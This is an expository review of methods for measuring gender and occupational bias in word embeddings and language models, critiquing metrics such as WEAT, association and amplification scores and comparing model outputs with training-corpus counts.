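Winogender is similar but pairs one occupation with another person, such as a customer. An invented example is "The mechanic phoned the customer because she had finished the repair". Testers call an item a "gotcha" if the right answer goes against the stereotype, as it does here. They use labour statistics to determine which gender is stereotypical for each job.

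These tests can give different results for the same model. The largest GPT-3 model leaned male in the probability test, but on Winogender sentences where the pronoun referred to the occupation, it was right more often for female pronouns (81.7%) than for male ones (76.7%).

CrowS-Pairs, from 2020, covers many kinds of stereotype with pairs of sentences that differ only in the words for a group. An invented pair might be "The women were too emotional to lead" and "The men were too emotional to lead". The score is the percentage of pairs in which the model assigns the stereotyped sentence a higher probability, so 50% means no overall preference. A sentence could be more probable just because it contains a more common name, so the test scores only the words that the two sentences share, given the words that differ.

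### The association and amplification scores

Testing whether a model exaggerates the associations in its training text requires a measure that works on both the text and the model's output. *How Far Can Bias Go?* (Thaler, Köksal and colleagues, 2024) uses two such measures.

The *stereotypical association score* starts from the shares of male and female words in passages that mention an occupation. It takes the *total variation distance* between these shares and a reference distribution, which is half the sum of the absolute differences, and averages this over all occupations. If the reference is an even split, the distance is just how far the share is from 50%. An occupation with 80% male words scores 0.30, and so does one with 80% female words. (Thaler and colleagues call the reference "normal" in one place, but they interpret low scores as closeness to a uniform distribution, which for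 two genders is an even split.)

The *amplification score* is

average over occupations of (share of women in the output − share of women in the training text)

Both scores have blind spots. Here are two invented models, each trained on text in which 80% of nurses and 20% of engineers are women:

| | Nurses who are women, text → output | Engineers who are women, text → output | Association score, text → output | Amplification score |
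|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharper contrast | 80% → 90% | 20% → 10% | 0.30 → 0.40 | 0 |
| Male default | 80% → 70% | 20% → 10% | 0.30 → 0.30 | −0.10 |

The first model strengthens both stereotypes, but its amplification score is zero because the changes cancel out. The second makes everyone more male, which leaves the association score unchanged. Its amplification score is negative, which Thaler and colleagues count as "de-amplification", even though the engineers have become more stereotyped. It therefore helps to see both scores, and preferably the figures for each occupation.

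Unlike the difference in PMI, the association score doesn't correct for how common male words are overall. If 70% of all gendered words in a corpus are male, an occupation that matches this average scores 0.20, while one with an even split scores 0. A similar pattern appeared in the web text that Thaler and colleagues studied, where construction jobs scored 0.37 and healthcare support 0.01. They attribute the low scores of typically female sectors to the general shortage of women in the text.

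### How WEAT can find bias in a neutral word

Ethayarajh and colleagues proved that word frequency can make a word score as biased on WEAT even if the text links it equally to both genders.

The problem comes from dividing by the lengths of the vectors. Suppose the vector for "door" has an inner product of 2 with both "he" and "she", so that by the PMI formula it is neutral. The length of a word's vector depends on how common the word is. If "door" has length 2, "he" 2.5 and "she" 2, then

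cosine of "door" with "he" = 2 / (2 × 2.5) = 0.4

cosine of "door" with "she" = 2 / (2 × 2) = 0.5

WEAT would classify doors as female. If the inner products were both −2 and the lengths stayed the same, it would classify them as male. Under the assumptions of the proof, a neutral word gets a neutral score only if the two attribute words are equally common. Ethayarajh and colleagues think people often miss this because pairs like "man" and "woman" have roughly similar frequencies. But "he" appears 11.8 million times in the 2021 English Wikipedia, and "she" only 3.5 million times.

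They also found that very short lists make the effect size meaningless. With one target word on each side, it is always 2 or −2, however small the difference in cosines. "Door" came out as more male than "curtain" when the attribute words were "masculine" and "feminine", but more female when they were "man" and "woman", with the maximum effect size both times. Longer lists don't have this defect, but the problem with frequency remains.

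### Why shuffling the text is the decisive test

In *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*, Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues (2023) tested how much frequency matters in practice. They trained word2vec and GloVe vectors on Wikipedia and scored the whole vocabulary with the difference in cosines. Common words scored as male on average with both programs, and rare words scored as female with GloVe.

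This alone doesn't show that the measure is flawed. Most Wikipedia biographies are about men, so common words might really be more associated with men, perhaps through second-order links that PMI can't detect. Nobody knows each word's true gender association, so the scores can't be checked against it.

Shuffling a corpus isolates the effect of frequency. Valentini and colleagues put every word of Wikipedia in a random position, and did this five times. Each word is exactly as frequent as before, but "scientist" now appears near "he" only as often as chance predicts, as does every other word. Because shuffling removes all real associations, direct or indirect, the correct score for every word is zero, and any pattern that remains must come from frequency.

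The male bias of common words remained. With both programs, it grew with frequency and was large for words that appear more than about 10,000 times. PMI showed no clear relationship with frequency, though it skewed slightly male throughout. Valentini and colleagues suggest that the measures reflect the greater frequency of male words themselves.

A companion paper by Valentini, Sosa and colleagues (2022), *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings*, suggests why this happens. They found that in shuffled text, common words end up with similar vectors simply because they are common. "He" is more common than "she", so other common words probably end up closer to "he". The dependence on frequency appeared under all 78 combinations of training settings they tried. It also appeared when they replaced the cosine with a measure based on distance, so dividing by length can't be the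 only cause. They didn't test the relational inner product that Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend, and it may or may not have the same problem.

Shuffling proves only that the artefact exists. A second experiment gives some idea of how much it contributes to scores in real text. Valentini, Sosa and colleagues kept Wikipedia in its normal order and deleted random sentences containing "he", until as few as 10,000 of its almost 12 million uses remained, while "she" stayed above 3 million. Random deletion makes "he" rarer without changing the kind of words it appears with, so a good measure's scores should hardly change. With GloVe, once "he" was rare enough, "war" and "battle" scored as more female than "hostess", and "lioness" scored as more male than "wrestler".

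That is an extreme change, and the similar correlations for PMI and vectors on job titles suggest that the artefact doesn't usually hide the real associations for occupations. It may affect countries more, because some are named far more often than others. The same distortion appeared when the attribute words were "rich" and "poor" or "African" and "European". With GloVe, common words shifted toward the more common attribute word and rare words toward the rarer one. A test that compares the vectors of country names with "rich" and "poor" could therefore sort countries partly by how often people write about them.

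Bias measures also depend on the length of the vectors, meaning how many numbers each one contains. Mirzaev, Schulte and colleagues (2019), in *Considerations for the Interpretation of Bias Measures of Word Embeddings*, trained vectors of different lengths on the same Wikipedia articles. The average gender bias of professions fell as the vectors got longer, probably because the cosine between any two words tends to shrink. The ranking of professions by bias was fairly stable from 128 numbers upward. It therefore seems safer to compare occupations within one set of vectors than to compare overall scores between sets.

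### How wording changes the result

Tests of a model's output avoid these problems with vectors, but their results depend heavily on the wording of the test sentence. DeepMind's report on Gopher, *Scaling Language Models* (2021), tested models of many sizes, the largest with 280 billion parameters. The researchers used two templates, "The [occupation] was a" and "The [occupation] is a", and added up the probabilities of male and female words that followed. They found no consistent relationship between a model's size and its bias, but changing "was" to "is" could alter the bias they measured.

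Counting only "male" and "female" also gave a substantially lower measured bias than counting a long list of gendered words. On Winogender, larger Gopher models were more accurate on every kind of sentence but still did considerably worse on the "gotcha" ones.

Templates may also exaggerate bias. *Using Natural Sentences* reports a larger preference for "he" with templates than with natural sentences, and suggests that a bare template gives the model too little context for the specific profession to affect its prediction. The word "desired" also produced more bias than its near-synonym "wanted".

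Prompt wording is a particular problem when researchers compare a base model with its post-trained version. Thaler and colleagues gave the base model unfinished statements and the post-trained models questions, because the base model didn't answer questions coherently. This is hard to avoid, but the prompts could explain part of any difference between the models. They used 23 prompts for each occupation, which should at least reduce the influence of any single phrase.

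### The choice of baseline

All these scores need a baseline, and the same output can look biased in opposite directions depending on the baseline used. Suppose that women make up 40% of the chief executives in a training text and 35% of those in the model's output. The output then has a smaller share of women than the training text, but a larger share than the American figures that Ju and colleagues used, in which 29% of chief executives are women.

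| Baseline | Share of women | Verdict on a model with 35% |
|---|---|---|
| Even split | 50% | Too few women |
| Labour statistics | 29% | Too many women |
| Training text | 40% | Amplifies the text's male skew |

*Measuring Normative and Descriptive Biases in Language Models Using Census Data* (Touileb, Øvrelid and Velldal, 2023) argues for reporting two scores. The *normative* score is the percentage of occupations for which a model gives each gender between 45% and 55%. The *descriptive* score is the percentage for which the model agrees with official statistics on whether the job is mostly female, mostly male or balanced.

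The 0.90 correlation that Caliskan-Islam and colleagues found can count as accuracy or as stereotyping, depending on the task. If someone asks who works as a roofer, a model needs accurate information about the workforce, and an answer implying that half are women would be wrong. But if someone asks for a story about a roofer, or for a ranking of applicants, the workforce share isn't a reason to assume that a particular person is a man. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues call the link "veridical" but argue that systems should compensate for the harmful associations that come with it.

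Touileb and colleagues tested ten models of an older type that fills in blanks, using sentences that say a man or woman has a certain job. Some results for American occupations, in per cent:

| Model | Normative score | Descriptive score | From mostly female jobs | From mostly male jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base | 17.25 | 43.29 | 39.93 | 0.95 |
| BERT large | 12.46 | 48.88 | 40.09 | 7.02 |
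| RoBERTa large | 0.31 | 42.81 | 42.81 | 0.00 |

The last two columns cast doubt on their conclusion that most of the models reflect the real distribution to some extent. RoBERTa's whole descriptive score came from mostly female jobs, and it didn't identify a single mostly male one, which is what would happen if it favoured women for nearly every occupation. A program that always answered "female" would probably also score about 43%, and BERT large scores only six points higher. The two French models had the opposite problem, with scores that came entirely from mostly male jobs. A descriptive score should therefore be compared with the score a constant answer would get.

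Labour statistics also differ between countries. BERT large scored 48.88% against American figures and 40.43% against British ones, though the two lists of occupations differ as well.

To test whether word frequencies explain a model's stereotypes, researchers need to compare the model with its training text. Comparing it with an even split or a census can show that it is unfair or inaccurate, but not where it learned the skew. The baseline also depends on which text is used and how associations are measured. In the Reddit phrases that Ju and colleagues counted, two in three nurses are men, whereas the PMI difference in Wikipedia links "nurse" strongly with women. A post-trained model has also learned from more than one body of text. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026) therefore compares Olmo 3 with the examples used in its post-training, where most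 of the 15 occupations studied appear mainly with men.

### Whether vector measures predict behaviour

Researchers often used WEAT to judge whether they had made a system fairer, which only makes sense if a lower score leads to fairer behaviour. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*. They increased or reduced the bias in word vectors, either by removing some stereotypical or anti-stereotypical sentences from the training text or by adjusting the finished vectors. They then used the vectors in programs for coreference in English and for hate speech detection in English and Spanish.

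A study of hundreds of trained models found no reliable correlation between WEAT and bias in applications that use word vectors. The main exception was a moderate correlation for coreference with word2vec vectors. The study recommended that researchers test applications directly.

In *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, Katô and Miyao (2024) replied that WEAT and the application tests it was compared with often measured different stereotypes. For example, one WEAT word list covered mathematics and the arts, while WinoBias covers occupations. They repeated the English experiments with 45 sets of word vectors and took the words for WEAT from the application tests.

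| Words used for WEAT | Correlation with WinoBias | Correlation with gender gap in hate-speech detection |
|---|---|---|
| Matched to the application | 0.83 to 0.91 | −0.14 to 0.33 |
| Original WEAT lists | −0.22 to 0.11 | −0.25 to 0.24 |

Matching the words made WEAT a good predictor for coreference but made little difference for hate speech. This is plausible because WinoBias depends quite directly on which occupation is closer to "he", while whether a tweet is hateful depends on much more than the associations of single words. Katô and Miyao add that in 2022 Cao and colleagues reported a similar benefit from matching words in language models.

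The high correlations don't justify using WEAT instead of testing the application. Katô and Miyao varied the bias by manipulating the words on their lists, or close neighbours of them, so their result shows that moving those words changes decisions about them. But ordinary models differ in many other ways. Even vectors with a WEAT score of zero produced an accuracy gap of about 0.1 on WinoBias, where accuracy runs from 0 to 1.

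## Counts in the training text compared with the model

The most direct way to test whether word counts explain a model's associations is to count the words in its training text. Most companies keep that text secret, so researchers have mainly studied a few open models, which tend to be small and are now fairly old.

### Early counts for BERT and GPT-2

Tan and Celis (2019), in *Assessing Social and Intersectional Biases in Contextualized Word Representations*, counted pronouns and occupations in the training text of BERT and GPT-2. BERT was trained on Wikipedia and a collection of books. GPT-2 was trained on a set of web pages called WebText, but only 250,000 of its documents were available. For each pronoun, they counted how many of the sentences containing it also mention a job held mostly by men or mostly by women in the American workforce.

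| Corpus | Sentences with "he" / "she" | Share with a mostly male job, "he" / "she" | Share with a mostly female job, "he" / "she" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books | 18.7 million / 13.5 million | 0.51% / 0.32% | 0.24% / 0.28% |
| Wikipedia | 16.3 million / 4.8 million | 3.26% / 1.90% | 3.39% / 3.39% |
| WebText (part) | 299,000 / 95,500 | 2.35% / 1.55% | 1.13% / 1.74% |

In all three corpora, mostly male jobs are more common in sentences with "he" (including "him" and "his") than in sentences with "she" (including "her" and "hers"). Mostly female jobs are more common with "she" in the books and WebText, but in Wikipedia they are equally common with both.

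The models' vectors showed these skews only inconsistently. Tan and Celis ran a set of gender tests similar to WEAT. The smaller BERT model had a significant stereotypical result on 32% of them and the larger one on 12%. Two sizes of GPT-2 had such results on 24% and 15%, compared with 73% for a set of older word vectors. This is weak evidence either way, because the tests about jobs compared whole groups of jobs, and many of the tests weren't about jobs.

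### OLMo and its training text

Thaler and colleagues compared the text and the model for each of 220 occupations. They studied OLMo 7B, an early Olmo model whose training corpus, Dolma, is public. Dolma has about three trillion tokens, so they sampled up to 100,000 documents for each occupation. They then looked for sentences that contain both the occupation and a gender word, such as "he" or "she", "husband" or "wife", or "uncle" or "aunt".

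To measure the model's output, the study used 23 prompts per occupation and four decoding settings, and generated 50 texts for each combination. It did this with the base model and two post-trained versions. The first had only gone through *supervised fine-tuning*, which is training on example answers. The second, the final model, had also been trained on preferences between answers. These numbers multiply to just over 3 million texts, though the paper gives a total of over 16 million.

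Only 28 of the 220 occupations appeared more often with female words than with male ones in Dolma. The most female was "homemaker", at 84.8%. The results for the models, using the association score (the average distance from an even split) and the amplification score (the average change in women's share), were:

| | Association score | Change in women's share from the text |
|---|---|---|
| Dolma | 0.25 | |
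| Base model | 0.35 | −8.5 points |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 0.21 | +10.5 points |
| Final model | 0.25 | +27.1 points |

The final model has the same association score as its training text, Dolma, even though women are the majority in most occupations in the model and men are the majority in most occupations in Dolma. The scores can match because they don't account for which gender is the majority.

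### A male default or a sharper contrast?

Thaler and colleagues conclude that the base model amplifies the bias in its training text. Its output is more male than that text, and women's share fell in 21 of the 22 sectors of work. But the shift could reflect a male default, a sharper contrast between men's and women's jobs, or both.

The sector scores can be used to roughly check the changes that Thaler and colleagues report. Each score seems to measure how far all the jobs in a sector, pooled together, are from an even split. The four cleaning jobs have a reported score of 0.02. Averaging their separate distances would give at least 0.09, because one of them, "homemaker," is 35 points from even. If the jobs are pooled, a score can be converted back into a share of women, and the resulting changes are within two points of the reported ones.

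| Sector | Women in the text | Women in the base model's output | Odds of a woman multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installation and repair | 23% | 10% | 0.4 |
| Transportation | 20% | 10% | 0.4 |
| Construction | 13% | 7% | 0.5 |
| Healthcare practitioners | 41% | 30% | 0.6 |
| Computing and mathematics | 18% | 13% | 0.7 |
| Personal care | 58% | 52% | 0.8 |
| Education | 36% | 33% | 0.9 |
| Cleaning | 52% | 54% | 1.1 |

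The model sharpened the contrast between sectors and also shifted toward men by default. The female-to-male odds fell by half or more in manual jobs but hardly changed in education and cleaning, whereas a male default alone would have multiplied them by about the same number in every sector. A sharper contrast alone doesn't explain the changes either, because it should have made personal care, which leaned female in the text, more female, but personal care moved toward men. Healthcare practitioners were fairly close to an even split in the text and still had one of the largest falls.

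Some of the sharper contrast may come from the method. Three of the four decoding settings make likely words more likely, and a temperature of 0.7 can shift a 70–30 split by almost as much as the average fall in women's share. Thaler and colleagues found that decoding and the type of prompt (neutral, positive or negative) together explained only 2.2% of the variance in the base model's output, and 2.7% and 0.7% in the two post-trained models. Although these figures suggest a small effect, occupations differ so much that a shift of several points in all of them could still be a small part of the total variance.

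They also discarded any text that contained both male and female words, which can exaggerate a skew. Suppose that 30% of the gender words in texts about some job are female, and that each word is independent of the others. Among texts with one gender word, 30% count as female. Texts with three gender words are kept only if all three match, and 7% of those kept count as female. If the model's texts contain more gender words than the passages from Dolma, the model will seem to amplify the skew even if it copies the frequencies perfectly. The real effect is probably much smaller, because a text often repeats the same person's pronoun.

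A difference in context might explain the male default better than decoding or discarding, which should both push a mostly female sector further toward women. The counts cover all sentences that mention a job, while the model continued openings such as "On a typical day, the plumber" or "I hired a plumber who is". If writers use "he" more often in sentences like these than in others, a model that matched its training text exactly would still look too male. Testing this would require counting gender words after similar openings in Dolma.

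It is also unclear whom the gender words refer to. "The plumber fixed her sink" counts as a female text about a plumber in both Dolma and the model's output, even if "her" refers to a customer.

### What post-training changed in OLMo

Comparing the base model with the post-trained versions is harder, because they received different prompts. A request such as "Describe a specific person who is a plumber" may well produce more women than an unfinished statement, even from the same model. The low explained variance can't show whether this happened, because Thaler and colleagues calculated it separately for each model, and no model received both kinds of prompt.

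But the two post-trained versions received the same requests, and women's share was 16.6 points higher in the final model, so the preference stage very likely raised it. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* similarly found that every stage of post-training in the newer Olmo 3 increased the odds that the model would make a person a woman.

The increase in OLMo 7B was uneven. Women's share was 52 points higher in the final model than in Dolma for the life and social sciences and 51 points higher for architecture and engineering, but only 10 points higher for construction and 7 for installation and repair. In the final model, most scientists and engineers were women, but most builders and mechanics were still men. Accordingly, women's share in the text correlated strongly with their share in the base model's output, but only moderately or weakly after post-training,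 which produces the assistant people would use.

### How many co-occurrences a fact needs

Counts can also predict how a model represents a relation internally. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, studied factual relations, such as the one between a musician and an instrument. In the sentence "Miles Davis plays the trumpet", Miles Davis is the subject and the trumpet is the object. They tested whether one simple formula could stand in for all the layers of computation between the two:

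vector for the object ≈ W × vector for the subject + b

The subject's vector comes from a middle layer, and the model predicts its answer from the object's vector. W is a table of numbers and b is a vector, and both are the same for every musician. Merullo and colleagues estimated W and b from eight examples per relation.

A formula was tested by using it to calculate edits, such as a change to the vector for Miles Davis that should make the model answer "guitar". The *causality score* is the share of these edits that work. A relation with a score above 0.9 was considered almost perfectly linear.

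The researchers then counted how often each subject and object appear in the same training sequence. For two OLMo models, they made these counts at eight points during training, searching about two trillion tokens of Dolma for around 10,000 names and terms. They also studied GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model trained on the Pile, an 825-gigabyte collection of English text.

Across relations, the causality score had a correlation of 0.82 with the average number of co-occurrences. The correlation was only 0.66 with the frequency of the subject alone and 0.59 with that of the object. How often two words appear together therefore seems to matter more than how common either of them is. The average score passed 0.9 at roughly these counts:

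| Model | Average co-occurrences per pair |
|---|---|
| OLMo 7B | 1,000 |
| GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | 2,000 |
| OLMo 1B | 4,000 |

These thresholds held both early and late in training. They are averages over all the pairs in a relation, so not every pair has to appear a thousand times. A model can also recall a fact without a linear formula. Given a few examples in the prompt, OLMo 7B named the right constellation for 84% of stars, although stars and their constellations co-occurred only about 21 times on average and the causality score was 0.44.

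Merullo and colleagues also tried to infer frequencies from the model, which could be useful when a company publishes a model but not its training text. They fitted a statistical model to OLMo and applied it to GPT-J. Its estimates of how often an object appears were within a factor of ten of the true count 65% of the time, compared with 31% for always guessing the average. But the errors could be very large. "Princess Diana" appears 27,094 times in the Pile, and the estimate was 5,826 when the subject was Prince William and 131 when it was Prince Harry. Estimates of how often two terms appear together were less successful.

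The study left out stereotypes. Merullo and colleagues note that models associate pilots with men, but that "pilot" doesn't lead to "man" the way "France" leads to "Paris". A country has one capital, while a pilot can be a man or a woman.

Even if the thresholds applied to stereotypes, they probably wouldn't explain much about common occupations. Tan and Celis report that Wikipedia alone has about 163,000 sentences that combine a female pronoun with a mostly female job, and about 92,000 that combine a female pronoun with a mostly male job. In a corpus of trillions of tokens, "engineer" must appear with both "he" and "she" far more than a few thousand times. The thresholds might matter more for countries that the text rarely mentions.

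### Preferences without strongly gendered words

If a model's gender preferences come from words like "engineer" and "nurse", they should mostly disappear in sentences without such words. Belem, Seshadri and colleagues tested this with 28 models in *Are Models Biased on Text without Gender-related Language?* (2024).

Researchers measured each word's gender skew in the Pile by the difference in PMI, counting words within a window of ten. They then picked 500 fairly neutral words and asked ChatGPT to write sentences containing each word and a pronoun. They kept only the sentences that made sense with either pronoun and had no word skewed beyond a set limit. For example, 22 of the 28 models assigned a higher probability to "We appreciate that he's here" than to the version with "she".

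A model counts as neutral on a sentence if neither version is more than 1.65 times as likely as the other. On the set with the shortest generated sentences, models were neutral only 9% to 41% of the time. Belem and colleagues conclude that gender-related words can't be the only source of bias, and that the preference may not be a simple effect of the training text.

The low scores are weak evidence for this conclusion. A word with no skew in PMI still appears with "he" and "she" in the same ratio that the two pronouns have in the whole corpus. If "he" is three times as common as "she", as in Wikipedia, a model that copies the frequencies exactly should give "he" about three times the probability of "she" in a sentence of such words, and so would fail the test on every sentence.

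The direction of the preferences is harder to explain. Belem and colleagues also used the same limit to filter the WinoBias and Winogender sentences. The table shows the percentage of sentences in which a model preferred "she" minus the percentage in which it preferred "he".

| Model | Short generated sentences | WinoBias, filtered | Winogender, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 12B | +21 | −55 | −46 |
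| GPT-J | +13 | −45 | −55 |
| OLMo 7B | +48 | −72 | −67 |
| MPT 30B | +58 | −72 | −57 |
| OPT 6.7B | −51 | −62 | −46 |
| Llama-2 70B | −27 | −65 | −42 |

Pythia and GPT-J were trained on the Pile, so the counts from it match their training text. Both models preferred "she" in the generated sentences and "he" in the others, even though all the sentences had passed the same filter. Neither the overall frequency of "he" nor the gender skew of any single word can explain both results.

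Combinations of words might still explain the model's gender bias. The filter checks only the most skewed word in a sentence, so several words that each lean slightly toward "he" can add up. Two job titles in one sentence may also suggest a workplace, and writing about workplaces may mention men more often than writing that contains only one of the titles. ChatGPT's style could also affect the results for the sentences it generated. This evidence therefore counts against explanations based on single words, but not against those based on the text in general.

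Strongly gendered words seem to have some influence. When Belem and colleagues removed them from Winogender, most models became more neutral, by up to 12 percentage points. The results for the generated sentences barely changed, but those sentences had contained few such words.

The training text also mattered in a way that the counts didn't predict. A version of Pythia 12B trained on the Pile without duplicate documents had a preference of +49 in the short generated sentences, compared with +21 for the ordinary version. Removing duplicates had no consistent effect on how neutral the models were at other sizes of Pythia.

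### Diseases and the groups that have them

Medicine is a useful case because official figures show how common some diseases are in each group. *Cross-Care* (Chen, Gallifant and colleagues, 2024) counted how often the names of 89 diseases appear in the Pile within 50 to 250 tokens of words for a gender or for a racial or ethnic group. It compared these counts with models from two families, Pythia and Mamba, trained only on the Pile. For each disease, it ranked the groups by the score a model gave to sentences such as "[Disease] patients are usually [group] in America", averaged over ten wordings.

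The models' scores reflected the differences in the training text, regardless of the models' size and design, but matched the actual prevalence of diseases poorly. This fits the explanation that models learn these associations from word counts.

However, Chen and colleagues had reliable official data for only 15 of the 89 diseases. Their counts also don't separate "white" as a word for people from "white" in "white blood cells", because software that could do so was too slow for a corpus of this size. Such phrases could inflate the link between white people and diseases of the blood.

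The rankings also appear to use raw counts and raw scores, without correcting for how common each group's name is. If "white" is more common overall than "Pacific Islander", it will tend to rank higher for nearly every disease, both in the text and in the model. Some of the agreement between the two rankings could therefore reflect how common the names are rather than what the model learned about a particular disease.

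### Counts and human response times

*Modelling Implicit Bias in Gender–Career Associations*, by Porshnev, Kiy and colleagues, also compares word counts with the results of 802,070 British and American participants in the Implicit Association Test for gender and careers. People taking this test respond faster on average when men's names are grouped with career words and women's names with family words.

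If the associations come from language, people should respond faster to pairs of words that are closely linked in text. Porshnev and colleagues tested this with 675 variants of language models. The simplest variants only count how often words appear near each other. Others turn those counts into vectors, or use word2vec or large language models such as Llama. A variant passed their checks if adding it to word length and frequency clearly improved predictions of response times in both halves of the sample.

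| Type of model | Variants | Best correlation | Average correlation | Passed all checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct counts | 60 | 0.491 | 0.177 | 13% |
| Vectors of counts | 183 | 0.535 | 0.216 | 26% |
| word2vec | 360 | 0.597 | 0.208 | 29% |
| Large language models | 72 | 0.659 | 0.459 | 50% |

The best vectors of counts from 183 attempts explain about 29% of the variation in people's response times, which is impressive for such a simple method. But the average correlation across all the attempts corresponds to less than 5%, and most plain count models reproduce the human pattern badly.

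Training on more text didn't reliably help. Among the models that Porshnev and colleagues trained themselves, those that used 200 million words of British television subtitles did better on average than those that used two billion words from the web. Subtitles may be closer to the language people hear every day.

The large language models have the highest correlations, but the table omits the sign. For most of the simpler models, people responded faster to words that were closer together, as expected, but for the large language models and GloVe they responded more slowly. Porshnev and colleagues considered whether post-training to reduce bias could explain this, but GloVe has none. They also found that distances in the large language models depended heavily on whether a word was a personal name. People respond to names at a different speed from other words, so a high correlation could have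 little to do with gender.

Counts can also mislead in simpler ways. In GloVe, "business" is closer to "family" than to "career". Porshnev and colleagues suggest that this kind of closeness comes from the phrase "family business", which has nothing to do with gender.

### What correlation cannot show

Correlation measures whether two sets of numbers rise and fall together, not whether they are equal. Suppose women make up 10%, 30% and 50% of three occupations in the training text, and 40%, 60% and 80% in the model's output. The correlation is 1, even though the model's figures are all 30 points higher. Similarly, the output of the base version of OLMo can correlate strongly with Dolma and still be considerably more male.

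A correlation also doesn't show which words a model learned from. Jobs that often appear with "she" probably also appear with women's names and other words that lean female, and more of the people who do them are women. If a model learned only from these other words and not from pronouns, its output would still correlate with the pronoun counts. This is a realistic possibility, since gender analogies in word vectors survived when Korchinski and colleagues removed the direct co-occurrences.

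The correlation may not depend much on the specific corpus. Most large collections of English web text probably have similar skews, so OLMo's output might correlate almost as well with counts from text it wasn't trained on. Thaler and colleagues compared the output only with Dolma, OLMo's training corpus. Comparing it with a second corpus would have shown how much of the correlation is specific to Dolma.

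The study of factual relations has a somewhat stronger design because it follows the same relations as their counts increase during training. The thresholds didn't change between early and late versions of the model, which suggests that the amount of training isn't all that matters. But relations with many co-occurrences may also be easier to learn for other reasons. For example, writers may state a country's largest city in much the same words each time but a star's constellation in many different ways. To find out whether the counts themselves cause an association, researchers need to change only the counts and retrain the model.

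## Experiments that change the training text

If researchers edit a training text, retrain the model and keep everything else the same, any consistent difference between the old and new models must come from the edit. This avoids the problem with correlations because the researchers choose which words to change.

A difference between models trained on different texts can be attributed to the text only if it appears consistently across training runs, because training is partly random. The model starts from random numbers and goes through the text in a random order, so the same procedure gives a slightly different model each time. For *The MultiBERTs* (2021), Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues therefore trained BERT 25 times on the same text. To study the effect of gender-balanced text, they did 25 more runs that continued training existing models on it and another 25 that used it from the start.

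An edit can also change more than the skew. Deleting articles, for example, makes the corpus smaller, so researchers should compare the result with what happens when they delete the same number of articles chosen at random.

### Finding the articles that matter most

Word vectors are cheap to retrain, so researchers can run many such experiments on them. Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*, wanted to know how much each article in a corpus contributes to the bias of GloVe vectors:

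contribution of an article = bias with the article − bias without it

They measured bias with WEAT, mainly by comparing how closely science words and arts words are associated with male and female words. One corpus contained 1.4 million *New York Times* articles, far too many to remove one at a time and retrain. They estimated each contribution instead:

1. GloVe learns from a table of co-occurrence counts. Subtract the article's own counts from the table.
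2. In the trained model, each word's vector is at a minimum of the training penalty, where the slope is zero. With the new counts, the slope is no longer exactly zero.
3. Divide the change in slope by the curvature of the penalty. This gives roughly how far the vector would have to move to reach the new minimum.
4. Do this for each WEAT word in the article, then recalculate the WEAT score with the new vectors.

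The method is fast because it holds the neighbour vectors fixed, so it can treat each word separately.

To test the estimates, Brunet and colleagues removed sets of articles and retrained the vectors five times for each set. The estimates explained at least 98.5% of the variation in the actual changes in bias. Removing a set changed the bias significantly for 38 of the 40 sets chosen by the method, compared with 2 of 36 random sets.

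The *New York Times* vectors had a WEAT effect size of 1.14, and removing 1,000 selected articles, or 0.07% of the corpus, made it negative. The method chose articles using estimates from GloVe, but it also worked on word2vec, where removing 10,000 articles reduced the effect size from 1.35 to 0.11.

Most of the influential articles make intuitive sense. Obituaries of male astronomers increased the bias, and an article about the obstacles facing women in astronomy reduced it. But some influential articles contained none of the test's science or arts words, only related words alongside male or female ones, which fits the idea of second-order similarity. Direct counts also did poorly at finding the important articles. In the Simple English Wikipedia, removing the ten articles ranked highest by PMI, which is based on such counts, reduced the bias by 4%, while removing the ten that the new method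 identified reduced it by 40%.

A thousand articles can reverse the WEAT score without reversing how the newspaper writes about women and science. WEAT gives every word on its lists the same weight, and the vectors of rare words are easy to move. Many of the most influential articles were about astronomy or contained "hers", and "astronomy" and "hers" are the rarest words on their lists.

GloVe is trained only on word co-occurrence counts, so an article can affect its vectors only by changing those counts. It is unclear which counts matter. Transformers are trained on whole passages, so it is also unclear whether counts cause their associations.

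### Adding a copy with the genders swapped

Removing articles from the corpus loses information. *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed *counterfactual data augmentation*, which adds text instead. If the corpus contains "The doctor ran because he is late", the method adds "The doctor ran because she is late", and the model trains on both.

In the invented corpus where "scientist" appears 700 times with "he" and 300 times with "she", adding the swapped copies gives 1,000 appearances with each pronoun. "He" and "she" also become equally common across the whole corpus, so both the conditional frequencies and the difference in PMI are neutral.

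Lu and colleagues added copies of the training text with gendered words swapped, and tested this on two coreference resolution programs and a small pre-transformer language model. Bias in the coreference programs, measured as the average difference between the scores linking an occupation to "he" and to "she", fell by 66% in one and 68% in the other, and accuracy hardly changed. In the language model, occupations were on average about 5% more likely after one gender than the other, and swapping every gendered word reduced this to less than 1%. Without the swapped copies, bias grew as the models got better at their tasks, as one would expect if they were learning it from the text.

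Swapping words automatically causes several problems:

- "Her" can correspond to "him" or "his". "Her teacher was proud of her" should become "his teacher was proud of him", so the program has to analyse the grammar.
- Names can make a swap absurd, such as "King Elizabeth". Lu and colleagues therefore left gendered words alone when they referred to someone with a name.
- Some words have no counterpart. A program that swaps only pronouns and family words would turn "she breastfed her son" into "he breastfed his daughter".
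- Some pairs are outdated. The list included "manager" and "manageress", which treats "manager" as a male word, though it now covers both.

The exception for names also weakens the method. In the language model, swapping every gendered word reduced bias by 85%, while the version with the exception and the grammar rules reduced it by 46%. *It's All in the Name* (Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues, 2019) argues that the exception can even strengthen a stereotype. For example, a sentence that calls Tom a powerful executive is copied with "he" unchanged, so the corpus contains it twice.

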